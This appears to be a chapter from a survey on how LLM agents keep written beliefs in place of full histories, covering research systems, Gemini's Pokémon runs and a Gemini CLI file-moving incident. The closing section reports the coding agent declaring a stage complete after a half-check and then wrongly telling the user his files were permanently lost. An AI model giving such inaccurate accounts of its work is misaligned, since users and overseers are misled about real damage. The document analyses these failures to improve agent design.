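An agent can learn to keep the information it needs in its written belief. Lidayan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning and graded each belief separately from the outcome of the game. In a three-character version of Wordle, the grader computed from the history which characters were still possible in each position and gave a point only if the belief matched. With this training, the agent made an average of 9.0 wrong guesses per game, compared with 9.7 for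 an agent trained with the full history and 10.8 for one that wrote beliefs but wasn't graded on them.

That grader needs the rules of the game. For a programming task in which the agent questions a simulated user before writing code, they used a more general grader that needs no rules and scores a belief by how well the model can reconstruct the latest observation from it. With this grader, the belief-writing agent's code passed 47.9 percent of tests, compared with 45.5 percent without grading and 51.9 percent with the full history. However, the grader also rewards the agent for keeping details it will never need.

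They also compared ABBEL with their own reimplementation of MEM1, a 2025 system by Zhou, Qu and colleagues that makes one call per step and carries the model's whole reasoning forward as its memory. On a test in which the agent looked up answers to 16 questions at once, the full-history agent got 3.63 right on average, ABBEL with a penalty on long beliefs got 3.45, and MEM1 got 2.47. ABBEL needed at most about 730 tokens at a time, compared with 1,090 for MEM1 and 9,600 for the full history.

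Carrying reasoning forward also preserves bad reasoning. In one of MEM1's stored memories, the model infers which of two directors is older from the release years of their films. A short belief, however, can hide an error. One question asked whether the building at 200 West Street is taller than another, and an ABBEL belief recorded that the building at 110 West 7th Street is. At the next step, the model could not tell from that sentence that it had compared the wrong building.

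### Tracking the task and leaving the world out

Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, avoid some of these errors by limiting what the written belief has to represent. It tracks the agent's progress on the task, and they state explicitly that it is not a probabilistic estimate of the environment's state. It contains the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at this stage, the actions now available, and a few saved observations. In a single call, the model decides whether to save the last observation, identifies the current stage, and picks an action.

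If the task is to heat some milk, the stage might be "find the milk". The agent opens one cupboard after another and adds each attempt to the list so that it doesn't try the same one twice. It can leave out of the belief whether it left a cupboard door open, because that doesn't matter at this stage. If an open door matters later, the agent has to see it again or have saved the observation at the time.

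PABU completed 81.0 percent of tasks across eight environments, compared with 65.4 percent for the best earlier agent trained on the same example runs. Jiang and colleagues report this 15.6-point gain as a relative improvement of 23.9 percent. Most of the gain may come from better training runs rather than from the belief. In a separate test on ALFWorld with a small model, an agent trained on the original runs with full history succeeded 48.5 percent of the time. Replacing unhelpful actions in those runs with useful ones raised this to 84.5 percent, still with full history. Switching to PABU's belief raised it further to 90.0 percent and halved the text the model had to read.

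### Claims with a degree of certainty

In ABBEL, the model can express doubt in a belief by writing a word like "probably", but it doesn't have to. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) requires beliefs to show how certain they are. Each belief is a list of separate claims, and each claim is labeled confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The idea goes back to a 1964 article by Sherman Kent on how intelligence analysts should use words for probability.

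In one example, the agent is in a pantry with a closed door to the south. Its belief lists its location in the pantry as "confirmed", the south exit as "possible", and the cookbook's location as "unknown". After the agent opens the door, the exit becomes "confirmed".

A belief model uses the goal, the old belief and the latest observation to write a new belief. A policy model then uses the goal, the new belief and the same observation to pick an action. The belief must cover where the agent is, how the rooms connect, the condition of the objects it has seen, what it is carrying, and its progress on each part of the task, but it must not include plans.

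Singh and colleagues start both models from the same small open model. The belief model first imitates beliefs written by GPT-5.4 mini, mainly to learn the format. Then both models learn together by reinforcement learning, playing games and adjusting toward whatever earned more reward. The policy model gets 1 for finishing the game and 0 otherwise. The belief model's reward has five terms:

| Term | How the training program computes it | What it needs |
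|---|---|---|
| State tracking | Share of the new facts that the belief picked up, times one minus the share of outdated claims | A judge model that reads the old belief, the observation and the new belief |
| State correctness | Correct claims plus half of the partly correct ones, divided by all claims the judge could check | A judge model and the game's true state |
| Diversity | How evenly the claims spread over the seven labels, from 0 to 1 | A count of the labels |
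| Task success | γᵗ if the agent finishes the game, otherwise 0 | The outcome of the game |
| Format | 1 if the belief has the required structure, otherwise 0 | A check of the structure |

Here t is the step and γ is a discount that gives later beliefs less credit. The total is

R = format × ¼ (tracking + correctness + diversity + success)

Suppose an observation contains four new facts, the new belief includes three of them, and one of the belief's ten claims is out of date. The state-tracking score is then 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. If the judge can check eight claims and finds five correct, two partly correct and one wrong, the correctness score is 6/8, or 0.75. With 0.6 for diversity and 0.9 for success, the total is about 0.73. If the format is wrong, the total is 0.

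The diversity term stops the model from putting the same label on everything, but it can also give correct labels a low score. An agent that had correctly confirmed every claim in its belief would get 0 for diversity.

### Results on three kinds of text game

Singh and colleagues trained the system on Quest games from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. In Quest games, the agent has to find objects and use them in the right order. The researchers then tested the system on harder Quest games and on two kinds of game it had not trained on, Treasure and Cooking, with 200 test games of each of the three kinds. In Treasure, the agent searches a maze, and in Cooking, it has to find and follow a recipe.

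With a 3-billion-parameter model, Agent-BRACE won 72.8 percent of games on average, 14.5 points more than "direct action". The direct-action agent reads the full history, writes no belief and learns from the same success reward. The best rival, PABU, which also learned from Quest, trailed Agent-BRACE by 13.3 points. With a 4-billion-parameter model, Agent-BRACE averaged 79.3 percent, 5.3 points more than direct action.

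| Agent (4B model) | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.5 | 65.0 | 69.5 | 65.3 |
| Direct action | 74.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| MEM1 | 61.5 | 63.5 | 10.0 | 45.0 |
| PABU | 82.2 | 73.5 | 32.5 | 62.7 |
| Agent-BRACE | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 |
| Agent-BRACE with two labels only | 79.0 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 65.3 |
| Agent-BRACE without the two judged rewards | 72.0 | 72.0 | 82.0 | 75.3 |
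| Agent-BRACE without set topics or imitation | 79.0 | 74.0 | 55.0 | 69.3 |

On Cooking, the 4B version of Agent-BRACE scored 69.0 percent, below the 75.5 percent for direct action and no better than the same model without any training. Repeated runs gave nearly the same figures, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual run. The gap is probably due to the recipe, which a cooking agent has to remember. The full history keeps it word for word, while a belief model trained on Quest has had no training in copying recipes. The other two systems that discard most of the history did far worse, at 10.0 and 32.5 percent.

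Singh and colleagues also compare Agent-BRACE with a version that writes a plain summary, and they credit the difference to the labels. But they did not train the model that wrote the summaries. A fairer comparison is between the summaries and labelled claims from a belief model that they also left untrained during the games. With the 4B model, the labelled claims averaged 56.7 percent and the summaries 45.3, a difference of 11.4 points. Training the belief model along with the policy added another 22.6 points, about twice as much. With the 3B model, the two gains were in almost the same proportion.

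The gain was smaller on ALFWorld, where Agent-BRACE succeeded in 30.7 percent of tasks and direct action in 27.9 percent. This may be partly because the belief model sees the new observation but not the action that led to it. TextWorld's replies usually repeat the action, as in "You open plain door", but when ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens", the belief model can't tell what the agent just tried.

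### Do the labels work as probabilities?

A probability is well calibrated if, among all the claims given 75 percent, about 75 percent are true. To test their labels, Singh and colleagues assigned each a number, with "confirmed" as 1, "probable" as 0.75, "possible" as 0.5, "doubtful" as 0.25 and "unknown" as 0. They then computed the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

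Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability for claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. Over the first 14 steps of a game, the score fell from 0.40 to 0.28, while the share of claims marked "confirmed" rose from 21 to 52 percent. Singh and colleagues conclude that the belief becomes better calibrated as evidence comes in.

Both Brier scores that Singh and colleagues report are above 0.25, although they write that their score stays "well below" it. Someone who puts 50 percent on every claim scores exactly 0.25, which Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives as the score for a forecaster working by chance.

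The score fell from 0.40 at the start to 0.28 at step 14 because the agent had seen more of the house and could confirm more claims. The fall also doesn't show that the labels got better. At least 95 percent of "confirmed" claims were true, so their average score is at most about 0.05. If it is 0.05, the other claims must have averaged about 0.49 at the start and about 0.53 at step 14. By this arithmetic, the uncertain claims did not improve.

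Much of the error comes from counting "unknown" as a probability of 0. Claims with that label were true 68 percent of the time early on and 54 percent later. The instructions to the belief model define "unknown" as having no evidence, not as being sure that something is false. They define the other labels by evidence too: "confirmed" means that the agent saw it this turn, "almost certain" that it saw it earlier and nothing has contradicted it since, and "possible" that it hasn't been there but has some reason to think so. On this reading, the labels record where a claim came from, so they make poor probabilities.

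The belief model doesn't always follow these definitions either. In the pantry example, the observation is that the shelf is empty. The belief model describes the shelf as "probable" and "currently empty as observed", but on the next line it lists whether the shelf holds any items as "unknown". Singh and colleagues present this belief as an example of correctly encoded uncertainty.

Even with perfect numbers, separate labels would not record which values go together, as a belief state does. In the Mastermind game, the possible codes were 4518, 4527 and 4537. Separate claims that the third digit may be 1, 2 or 3 and that the last may be 7 or 8 would allow six codes, three of which the agent has already ruled out. A probability for each whole code would avoid this. Similarly, finding the key in the kitchen of a house should rule out every other location for it, but with separate claims the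 model has to change each one individually, and could miss some.

The labels still seem useful for choosing actions. When Singh and colleagues retrained the system with only "confirmed" and "unknown", its average fell from 79.3 to 65.3 percent for the 4B model and from 72.8 to 68.3 percent for the 3B. An agent can decide to check a "possible" exit before relying on it without knowing the exact odds. But retraining with fewer labels changes both the belief model's output and the policy model's input. Shuffling the labels on a trained agent's claims would more directly test whether the policy uses them.

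### What the training assumes about the world

The five topics in Agent-BRACE's belief suit a text adventure, where nearly everything that matters is a room, an exit or an object. In an open world, nobody can list the topics in advance. A household robot may need to note that someone is asleep or that the floor is wet. Singh and colleagues leave it to future work to have the agent find its own topics. Their version without set topics also omits the imitation stage, so the ten-point drop to 69.3 percent reflects both changes. That result is below the 74.0 percent for direct action, which needs neither set topics nor an imitation stage.

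The reward for correctness depends on a judge that compares each claim with the true state of the game, which only a simulator can supply. The agent doesn't need the true state after training, so one could train it in a simulator and use it elsewhere. But the judge isn't shown what the agent has observed, so it can't tell a well-founded claim from a lucky guess. The judge is also instructed to mark a claim as only partly correct if it says "unknown" about something visible in the true state. An agent that says it hasn't looked in a drawer may therefore get half marks, while one that guesses the contents correctly gets full marks.

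This could teach the model what TextWorld houses are usually like, which would help in Quest and might mislead it elsewhere. One ablation fits that explanation. Without the two judged rewards, the 4B system fell from 88 to 72 percent on Quest and from 81 to 72 on Treasure, but rose from 69 to 82 on Cooking, where it beat direct action. Singh and colleagues don't explain the rise, and it comes from a single ablation with one model. The overall average dropped by only four points, which is encouraging for someone who wants to train an agent where no simulator exists.

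### Sentences or structured data

All of these beliefs are in ordinary language, but a program could check structured data more easily. *State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) tested how the format affects open models with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The harness described the pegs in sentences, as a dictionary such as {"A": [2,1,0], "B": [], "C": []}, or as a grid of numbers with −1 in the empty places.

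Sentences were the safest choice. Llama 3.3, the largest model, scored 0.67 out of 1 with sentences, 0.27 with the dictionary and 0.22 with the grid. Some models mistook −1 for a disk and tried to move it. One 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 scored higher with the dictionary than with sentences, 0.45 against 0.33, but the difference could be due to chance. In a second game, which calls the same object by several names, a fully symbolic format removed the words the models needed to tell an enemy from a goal.

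These models are much weaker than current ones, and the problem may be fading. Newer agents, including one discussed below, read structured state without obvious trouble. In the same experiments, Wong and colleagues also gave models either the full history or a running summary of at most 25 tokens. In Hanoi, the 14B model scored 0.35 with the history, 0.49 with its own summary and 0.57 with a perfect description taken from the simulator. A player needs to know only the arrangement of the disks, so the last score shows how often the model fails even when it knows the state exactly. Errors in the summary lowered its score by 0.08, far less than poor planning did.

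In a grid world where the agent has to fetch an object, the results were the opposite. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model succeeded 24 percent of the time with a summary, and 68 percent when it also drew its own map in text characters. When Wong and colleagues gave it a correct map from the simulator instead, it succeeded only 16 percent of the time. Drawing the map evidently made the model work out where things were, while reading a finished map in an unfamiliar layout did not. So part of the benefit of a written belief may come from writing it, and an agent that receives its state from a separate program would not get that part.

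### When a text can stand in for the history

A text is strictly sufficient to replace the history if any two histories that produce the same text lead to the same predictions about what happens next, whatever the agent does. Suppose one agent has heated an apple and another hasn't, and both have the written belief "I am at the fridge and holding an apple". This text isn't sufficient because it doesn't record whether the apple has been heated. It would be enough if the task were only to put an apple in the fridge.

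Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, use a looser standard that people can test. They take a fixed agent and ask whether it succeeds about as often with the short state as with its full history. They also prove how this relates to a stricter standard, under which the agent has to act the same way in both cases. With J for the rate of success, and B for the total difference in the agent's action probabilities over all steps,

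J(history) − J(state) ≤ B

An agent that acts almost the same way from a written state as it would from the full history will succeed almost as often. But it can also succeed while acting differently, since it may search the rooms in a different order and still find the apple. Judging a state by the agent's success therefore allows shorter states than judging it by whether the actions match, but that measure depends on the agent and the task.

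A Python program updates their state from the last state, the last action and the new observation, and the agent reads the result as structured data rather than free text. Each family of tasks gets its own program. A language model proposes changes to it, and a search keeps the versions that do well. A version is acceptable if the agent keeps at least 90 percent of its full-history success and reads less than it would with the starting program. The agent runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, a far stronger model than those in Agent-BRACE.

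Over 254 test tasks in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld (a text simulation of science experiments), the agent succeeded 81.9 percent of the time with the short state and 80.2 percent with the full history. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to +5.3 points, so any loss from using the short state is probably small. An agent that got only its most recent steps, cut to about the same length as the short state, succeeded 71.9 percent of the time. In a grid world with up to 576 steps, the state stayed at about 250 tokens while the history grew to 27,500.

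This is much better than the untrained beliefs in ABBEL, partly because code applies the same rule each time, without memory errors, and the search has tested that rule on many games. The method requires about 6,000 practice games and a separate program for each kind of task. For two of the ten kinds, fetching two objects and an experiment with forces, the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps.

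Free text alone may be enough for forecasting agents. Murphy built one that searches the web for evidence on a yes-or-no question and records its belief as a written summary with a numerical probability. On 92 questions, the agent scored 75.1 when it kept only its latest belief and search result, and 72.7 when it kept everything, on an index where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The difference could be noise, and Murphy doesn't claim that the summary is sufficient. Omissions are also easier to recover from in this task, because the agent's searches don't change the world and it can look up a lost fact again.

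It can be hard to tell in advance which facts a text must include. Chittepu and colleagues hid parts of the state from the agent one group at a time. Hiding the agent's current location lowered success by about 5 points, while hiding the record of its progress lowered it by 36 points. In the tasks that involve cleaning an object, the agent never mentioned the entries that mark which objects are clean in its reasoning or actions, so someone shortening the state by hand might well have deleted them. Without those entries, its success fell from 73 to 4 percent. It found the object, picked it up, and kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps.

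## Gemini playing Pokémon and the false item in its notes

The agents in the previous section played games of at most a few hundred steps. In 2025, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro played all of *Pokémon Blue*, a 1990s Game Boy game, in a run of more than 100,000 steps. The player walks through towns and caves, trains creatures, and often needs a particular item or ability to get past an obstacle. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, built the harness and streamed the game live. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), describes the runs. During the first run, Gemini spent many hours looking for an item that isn't in the game.

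### What the harness recorded and what Gemini wrote

Each turn, the harness sent Gemini a screenshot with a grid drawn over it, along with text taken from the game's memory (RAM), such as the player's position and the condition of the player's Pokémon. Gemini replied with button presses. The harness carried them out, waited for the game to update, and started the next turn. Gemini could also hand hard problems to other copies of itself, one that planned routes and another that solved puzzles that involve pushing boulders onto switches.

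Gemini needed the text because it read the Game Boy's graphics poorly. For part of the game, Zhang removed the images, and Gemini played about as well without them. Misread images therefore can't explain much of what went wrong.

The harness also kept a map, which recorded each explored tile's coordinates, type (such as grass or water) and number of visits. The rest of the long-term record was in words. Gemini kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, plus others for things such as exploration and backup plans. About every 100 turns, the harness replaced the recent messages with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. Gemini had no free-form notebook. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang's description of the project, lists one only as a possible future feature.

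The first run took 106,505 steps over 813 hours, according to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon*, a post about a similar project. At that pace, 100 turns last about 46 minutes. After 100 turns, Gemini could use what it had seen or inferred only if that information was in a summary, a goal or the map. Keeping everything would have caused other problems, because Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans when the context grew far beyond 100,000 tokens, though Google's report calls this observation anecdotal.

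Every 25 turns, another copy of the model, called Guidance Gemini, read the same context, criticized the recent play and tried to point out hallucinations, or things the model had made up. It also wrote a "walkthrough" suggesting what to do next. Zhang warned that the walkthrough came from Gemini's training data and could often be wrong.

### How the search for the Tea began and why it lasted

In *Pokémon Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys water, soda or lemonade from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the remakes, *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, the guard instead wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in *Blue*. Gemini had been trained on text about both versions, and it applied the remakes' rule to the original.

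In planning terms, Gemini had a false precondition for passing the guard. It assumed the player must hold the Tea, but the game actually requires a drink. Reasoning backward from that assumption gives the goal "find the Tea", which would be a good goal in the remake. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini made this mistake at several points and spent "many, many hours" trying to find the Tea or give it to the guard.

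Google's report groups the Tea search with other fixations that came from goal-setting and from Guidance Gemini, but it doesn't show the goal list from that time. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on the report, says that once a hallucination like the Tea was in the goal list, the model kept pursuing it. This is probably what happened, because the search lasted many hours, and the messages in which it began would have left Gemini's context before it ended. Gemini would then have seen a task already in progress, without any sign that it came from memories of another game. However, Gemini could also have made the same mistake each time it returned to the guard, and the published account isn't detailed enough to tell which happened.

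Failing to find the Tea was also weak evidence that it didn't exist. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that the Tea exists and thinks it is equally likely to be in any of 20 places. After searching n of them and finding nothing, it should put the probability that the Tea exists at

P = 0.95(1 − n/20) / [0.95(1 − n/20) + 0.05]

After the agent has searched ten places and found nothing, its confidence that the item exists is still about 90 percent. It falls below 50 percent only after the nineteenth. This assumes the agent remembers every place it has searched. If its summaries leave some out, it will search them again and stay confident for longer.

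Gemini could have tested the rule much faster by giving the guard a lemonade. But under the false rule a lemonade was irrelevant, so Gemini had no reason to try. The RAM data didn't help, because it described the current state of the game, not the rules for getting past the guard. Guidance Gemini was a poor check on this kind of error, since it had the same training and read the same context.

### Context poisoning and the black-out strategy

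*Gemini 2.5* uses "context poisoning" to mean misinformation about the game getting into many parts of the context, such as the goals and summaries, which can take a very long time to undo. This is a form of state drift in which the error is written in several places.

An error lasts longer when it has several copies, because one copy can restore another. Suppose the goal list, a summary and the latest critique all mention the Tea. If Gemini deletes the goal but then reads the summary, it may add the goal again. If each copy has a 50 percent chance of disappearing at each update, and any surviving copy restores the others, then all three disappear in the same update only one time in eight. The error lasts eight updates on average, compared with two for a single copy.

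Google's report describes Gemini repeating the same false statements and pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals. In one example, Gemini planned to walk in and out of a house to try to make a guard move.

Context poisoning also led to what the report calls the "black-out" strategy. When all of the player's Pokémon faint, the player loses half their money and reappears at the nearest Pokémon Center. Gemini sometimes made its whole team faint on purpose to leave a place instead of walking out. This is a reasonable plan if an agent's notes wrongly show that there is no exit. It also gets the agent out, so the agent receives no signal that the note was false.

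### Why the second run took half as long

Gemini finished its first run on May 2, 2025, after 813 hours. It started the second on May 22 and finished in 406.5 hours. A person needs about 26 hours for the main story, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokemon*. The magazine blamed the length of the first run on the Tea and on "panic". Google uses that word for periods when Gemini kept writing that it had to heal its team or escape, and sometimes stopped using the route planner. But Google's report doesn't give the hours lost to the Tea or to panic, and the two runs differed in many other ways.

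The second run used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and had the finished harness from the start, whereas Zhang was still changing the harness during the first run. He added the boulder-puzzle helper after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in a cave called Victory Road and was making slow progress on the others. He also told Gemini that it had to talk to a character twice to get a key. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue* reports that he limited the use of escape items and corrected glitches. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* warned at the time that the stream was not a rigorous benchmark.

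Chance could also have made a difference, since there was only one run of each kind. In the Safari Zone, where the player has 500 steps per visit to find two abilities, Gemini needed 17 attempts in the first run and 5 in the second. The second run also included a difficult optional dungeon that the first skipped.

One change in the second run did target errors like the one about the Tea. The prompt told Gemini to act as if it were completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. Google reports that this seems to have worked at least partly, because Gemini avoided several hallucinations from other games. But it may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge at a few critical points.

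That knowledge could be useful. In the first run, Gemini remembered that the player has to cut down a tree to get out of one city. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon*, a 2026 account of several Pokémon projects, credits this memory with getting Gemini much further than an early Claude model got. A less drastic fix would be to keep such memories but mark them as unchecked, as Xiao and colleagues' robot does with its guesses. Gemini could then have written "the guard may want Tea" and offered a drink as well.

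### What newer models have done

Later models have finished Pokémon games faster or with less help. Much of the detailed evidence about false notes comes from Claude Plays Pokémon, a stream run by David Hershey of Anthropic. Its harness gives the model less information than Zhang's did, so Claude relies more on the screen and on note files it writes.

| Model | Game | Harness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
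| GPT-5.1 | *Crystal* | Fairly minimal | Finished in 108 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro | *Crystal* | Screenshots, RAM data, and the option to write its own tools | Finished in 17 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | *Red* | Screenshots with some labels, and note files | Reached Victory Road but still stuck there at 230,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | *Red* | Similar, plus zooming and saved screenshots | Finished in May 2026 |
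| Claude Fable 5 | *FireRed* | Screenshots only, with no map or RAM data | Finished by June 2026 |

The harnesses also changed between Claude models. Opus 4.7 could enter more button presses per step than its predecessors but no longer had a second Claude to criticize its play. By early 2026, Gemini had finished *Blue* with a harness about as simple as Claude's. Gemini had no map or ready-made helpers, although it could write programs to find routes.

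Zhang's own race, introduced in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, is a fairer comparison because both models played the same game. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four. But Gemini 3 Pro also lost hours because it assumed, without testing, that the left and right buttons worked the game's radio, when it needed up and down.

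In another puzzle, the RAM data didn't show that some boulders had fallen. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the data didn't match the screen, and this got it out of a loop.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* presents the *FireRed* run as evidence of better vision. But *FireRed* is one of the remakes that contain the Tea, so the knowledge that misled Gemini is correct there. *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* found that the model's reasoning relied on information that wasn't on the screen. Success in *FireRed* therefore doesn't show whether the model would give up a false memory when the game contradicts it.

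Models have improved quickly at other games too. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen 2026) reports that leading models win over 90 percent of games of this card-based adventure at the easiest setting, and up to 20 percent at the hardest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that finishing the puzzle game cost $571. But we can't tell from a win how many false beliefs the agent held while playing, or for how long.

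### Telling the causes apart

An agent can have a false estimate because it misread the screen, because its prior knowledge was wrong, or because it never rechecked a note. In the Claude runs, these causes often combined.

Opus 4.5 spent about four days and 8,000 steps walking around a gym, looking for a way in. A tree it could cut down was in plain view, but the model was looking for an open path and even tried to cut through the roof. It left, and when it came back over 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately. Poor vision can't be the whole explanation, because the same model saw the tree easily once it was no longer looking for something else.

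Opus 4.5 was stuck for even longer in an office building called Silph Co., where it needed a key card that lay on the floor. The search took just over 50,000 steps, while the entire run before it had taken 29,000. According to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon*, Opus 4.5 was convinced that items on the ground were worthless, and often mistook the card for an unimportant character. It therefore had no reason to look closely at items, and when it misidentified the card, it missed evidence that its belief was wrong.

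In later Pokémon games, Pokémon Centers have red roofs and shops have blue ones. In one city of the version Claude played, the Pokémon Center's roof is blue, and every Claude model at first took it for the shop, mainly because of this prior knowledge. Opus 4.7 made this mistake even though the building had "Poké" written on it. When the model then found the real shop, it used a saved screenshot to work out which building was the Pokémon Center.

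Unchecked notes did more damage in a mansion where switches open and close barriers. Opus 4.5 couldn't work out which switch did what, kept recording its wrong conclusions, and took 112,000 steps to find the key it needed. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* reports that one false assumption in a note could waste days, while a good note could let Claude play about as well as a person. The same model had failed to pick up an item it needed to move boulders. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* reports that it later realized this and quickly went back, with its stored notes helping it find the way.

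Deleting notes is also risky. A viewer of the stream recalled that Opus 4.6 once wrote down what the switches in Victory Road look like, which helped it with later puzzles. It then deleted the note while tidying its files and remained stuck in Victory Road for months.

A viewer had the impression that Opus 4.7 is quicker than Opus 4.5 to abandon an approach that isn't working. In Silph Co., Opus 4.7 mistook a door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out how to use the key card. It gave up, did something else, and solved the problem when it came back.

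Researchers could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If an agent still makes the mistake when given a correct description of the screen, misreading isn't the cause. To separate a false note from false prior knowledge, they could save the game where the agent is stuck and restart the same model there without its notes. If it went looking for the Tea again, the error would have to come from its training or from something still in the prompt. If it bought a lemonade, the old notes were probably sustaining the error. They would need to repeat this many times, because a model can act differently from one attempt to the next, but each restart would take far less time than a whole game, which takes weeks.

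## A coding agent that moved files into a folder that did not exist

Gemini's search for the Tea wasted hours of play but did no harm outside the game. A coding agent works on someone's real files, and a wrong estimate can damage them within a few commands.

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, asked Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, to reorganize a folder on his Windows computer. The agent lets a Gemini model run commands on the user's machine. Within a few commands the files had vanished, and Gemini wrote that it had lost them for good. Journalists reported a deletion, but Gemini had actually been wrong about where it put the files. Gupta later found them at the top level of his C: drive.

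### The commands and the state of the disk

The folder was a test directory for Gupta's experiments with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He asked Gemini to rename it and to move its files into "anuraag_xyz project". Gemini replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and went on to the files. Readers quoted its two main commands in a Hacker News discussion, which survives in a copy on frontpage:

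`mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

The first command creates a folder. The two dots stand for the parent of the current folder, in this case the desktop. The second command moves every file into the new folder. The asterisk matches files but not subfolders, so the subfolders stayed behind and Gemini tried to move them separately.

*Remediation*, Vanlightly's essay on what happens after an agent makes a mistake, goes through the transcript. Gemini moved the files as if the new folder existed, listed the old folder, found no files there and reported that this stage was complete. Gupta then looked on his desktop and found no new folder. When he asked Gemini to undo the operation, it couldn't find the files either.

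| Step | Gemini's estimate | First published account | What the recovered files suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the folder | It is on the desktop | The command failed, so there is no folder | The command may have acted somewhere else |
| Move the files | They are in the new folder | Each file overwrites the one before | They went to the C: drive's top level |
| List the old folder | No files left, so the move worked | No files left, because all but one are gone | No files left, because they are elsewhere |
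| Search for the files | The data is lost | The data is lost | The data was intact |

Ars Technica's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, gives the first published account, which is the one that spread. It explains that when someone moves a file to a missing folder, Windows gives the file the folder's name. If a.txt, b.txt and c.txt are moved in that order, a.txt becomes a file called "anuraag_xyz project", b.txt replaces it under the same name, and c.txt replaces b.txt, so only c.txt survives, under the wrong name.

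### What Windows does when the folder is missing

This explanation is partly correct. In Command Prompt, the older of the two Windows shells, `move` renames a file when the target is not an existing folder, according to *move* in the tldr command reference. Gupta's post cited Microsoft for this behavior, but Microsoft's page on the command doesn't describe it. According to that page, `move` prompts before overwriting a file, unless a batch script runs the command or the user has turned the prompt off.

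The asterisk prevents a chain of overwrites because it gives `move` more than one file. Several readers in the frontpage discussion pointed out that `move` then stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file" if the target folder is missing. PowerShell, the newer shell, doesn't produce a chain of overwrites either. Its `move` is another name for the command in Microsoft's *Move-Item*, which gives the first file the folder's name and then reports an error because that name is taken.

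So a single `move *` shouldn't have destroyed the files in either shell. To destroy them, Gemini would have had to move them one at a time with the overwrite prompt turned off. Vanlightly describes a separate command for each file, but the command that readers quoted from the post uses the asterisk. A chain of overwrites would also have left one file called "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop, and a reader noticed that the transcript's listing didn't show one.

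Gupta had warned that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and that AI had helped write the analysis. The last comment in the discussion quotes a correction he made on GitHub, where Google publishes the agent's code. He had found the files in "the C:\ root", and he wrote that Gemini's responses and the later analysis by Gemini and Claude had misled him. He still considered what happened a bug, though a much less severe one.

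The correction reached few people. Mashable contacted Gupta for its report, *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025), and Google did not reply before publication, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. Vanlightly noted that Gupta's post was already gone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* still describes a permanent deletion, and a machine-written OECD entry, *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), calls the loss irreversible.

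Nobody in the discussion established why the files went to the C: drive. One reader guessed, before learning of the correction, that `mkdir` had created the folder in the wrong place. A fault in how the harness passes commands to Windows could cause this. Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. In *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect"*, GitHub's coding agent, Copilot (2026), traced an error in a different program to Node.js putting a backslash before each quotation mark. Command Prompt misinterprets that combination, which garbles the path.

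A backslash at the start of a Windows path means the root of the current drive. If a stray one ended up in front of Gupta's folder name, both commands could have acted on the C: drive without reporting an error. This is a guess, but it fits the files' location better than a chain of overwrites does.

### What a check would have caught

Gemini did check its work, but it checked only half of the result. In STRIPS terms, moving a set of files F has a delete list, which removes them from the old folder, and an add list, which puts them in the new one:

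old folder afterwards = old folder before − F

new folder afterwards = new folder before ∪ F

Gemini tested the first equation by listing the old folder. But the old folder looks the same whether the files arrived safely, overwrote each other or went to another part of the disk, so seeing no files there shouldn't have made Gemini any more confident that the move had worked.

The usual remedy is a read-after-write check. After each command that should change something, the agent reads back whatever should have changed and compares it with what it expected. Here the best time to check was right after `mkdir`, when a listing of the desktop would have shown no new folder and Gemini could have stopped before moving any files.

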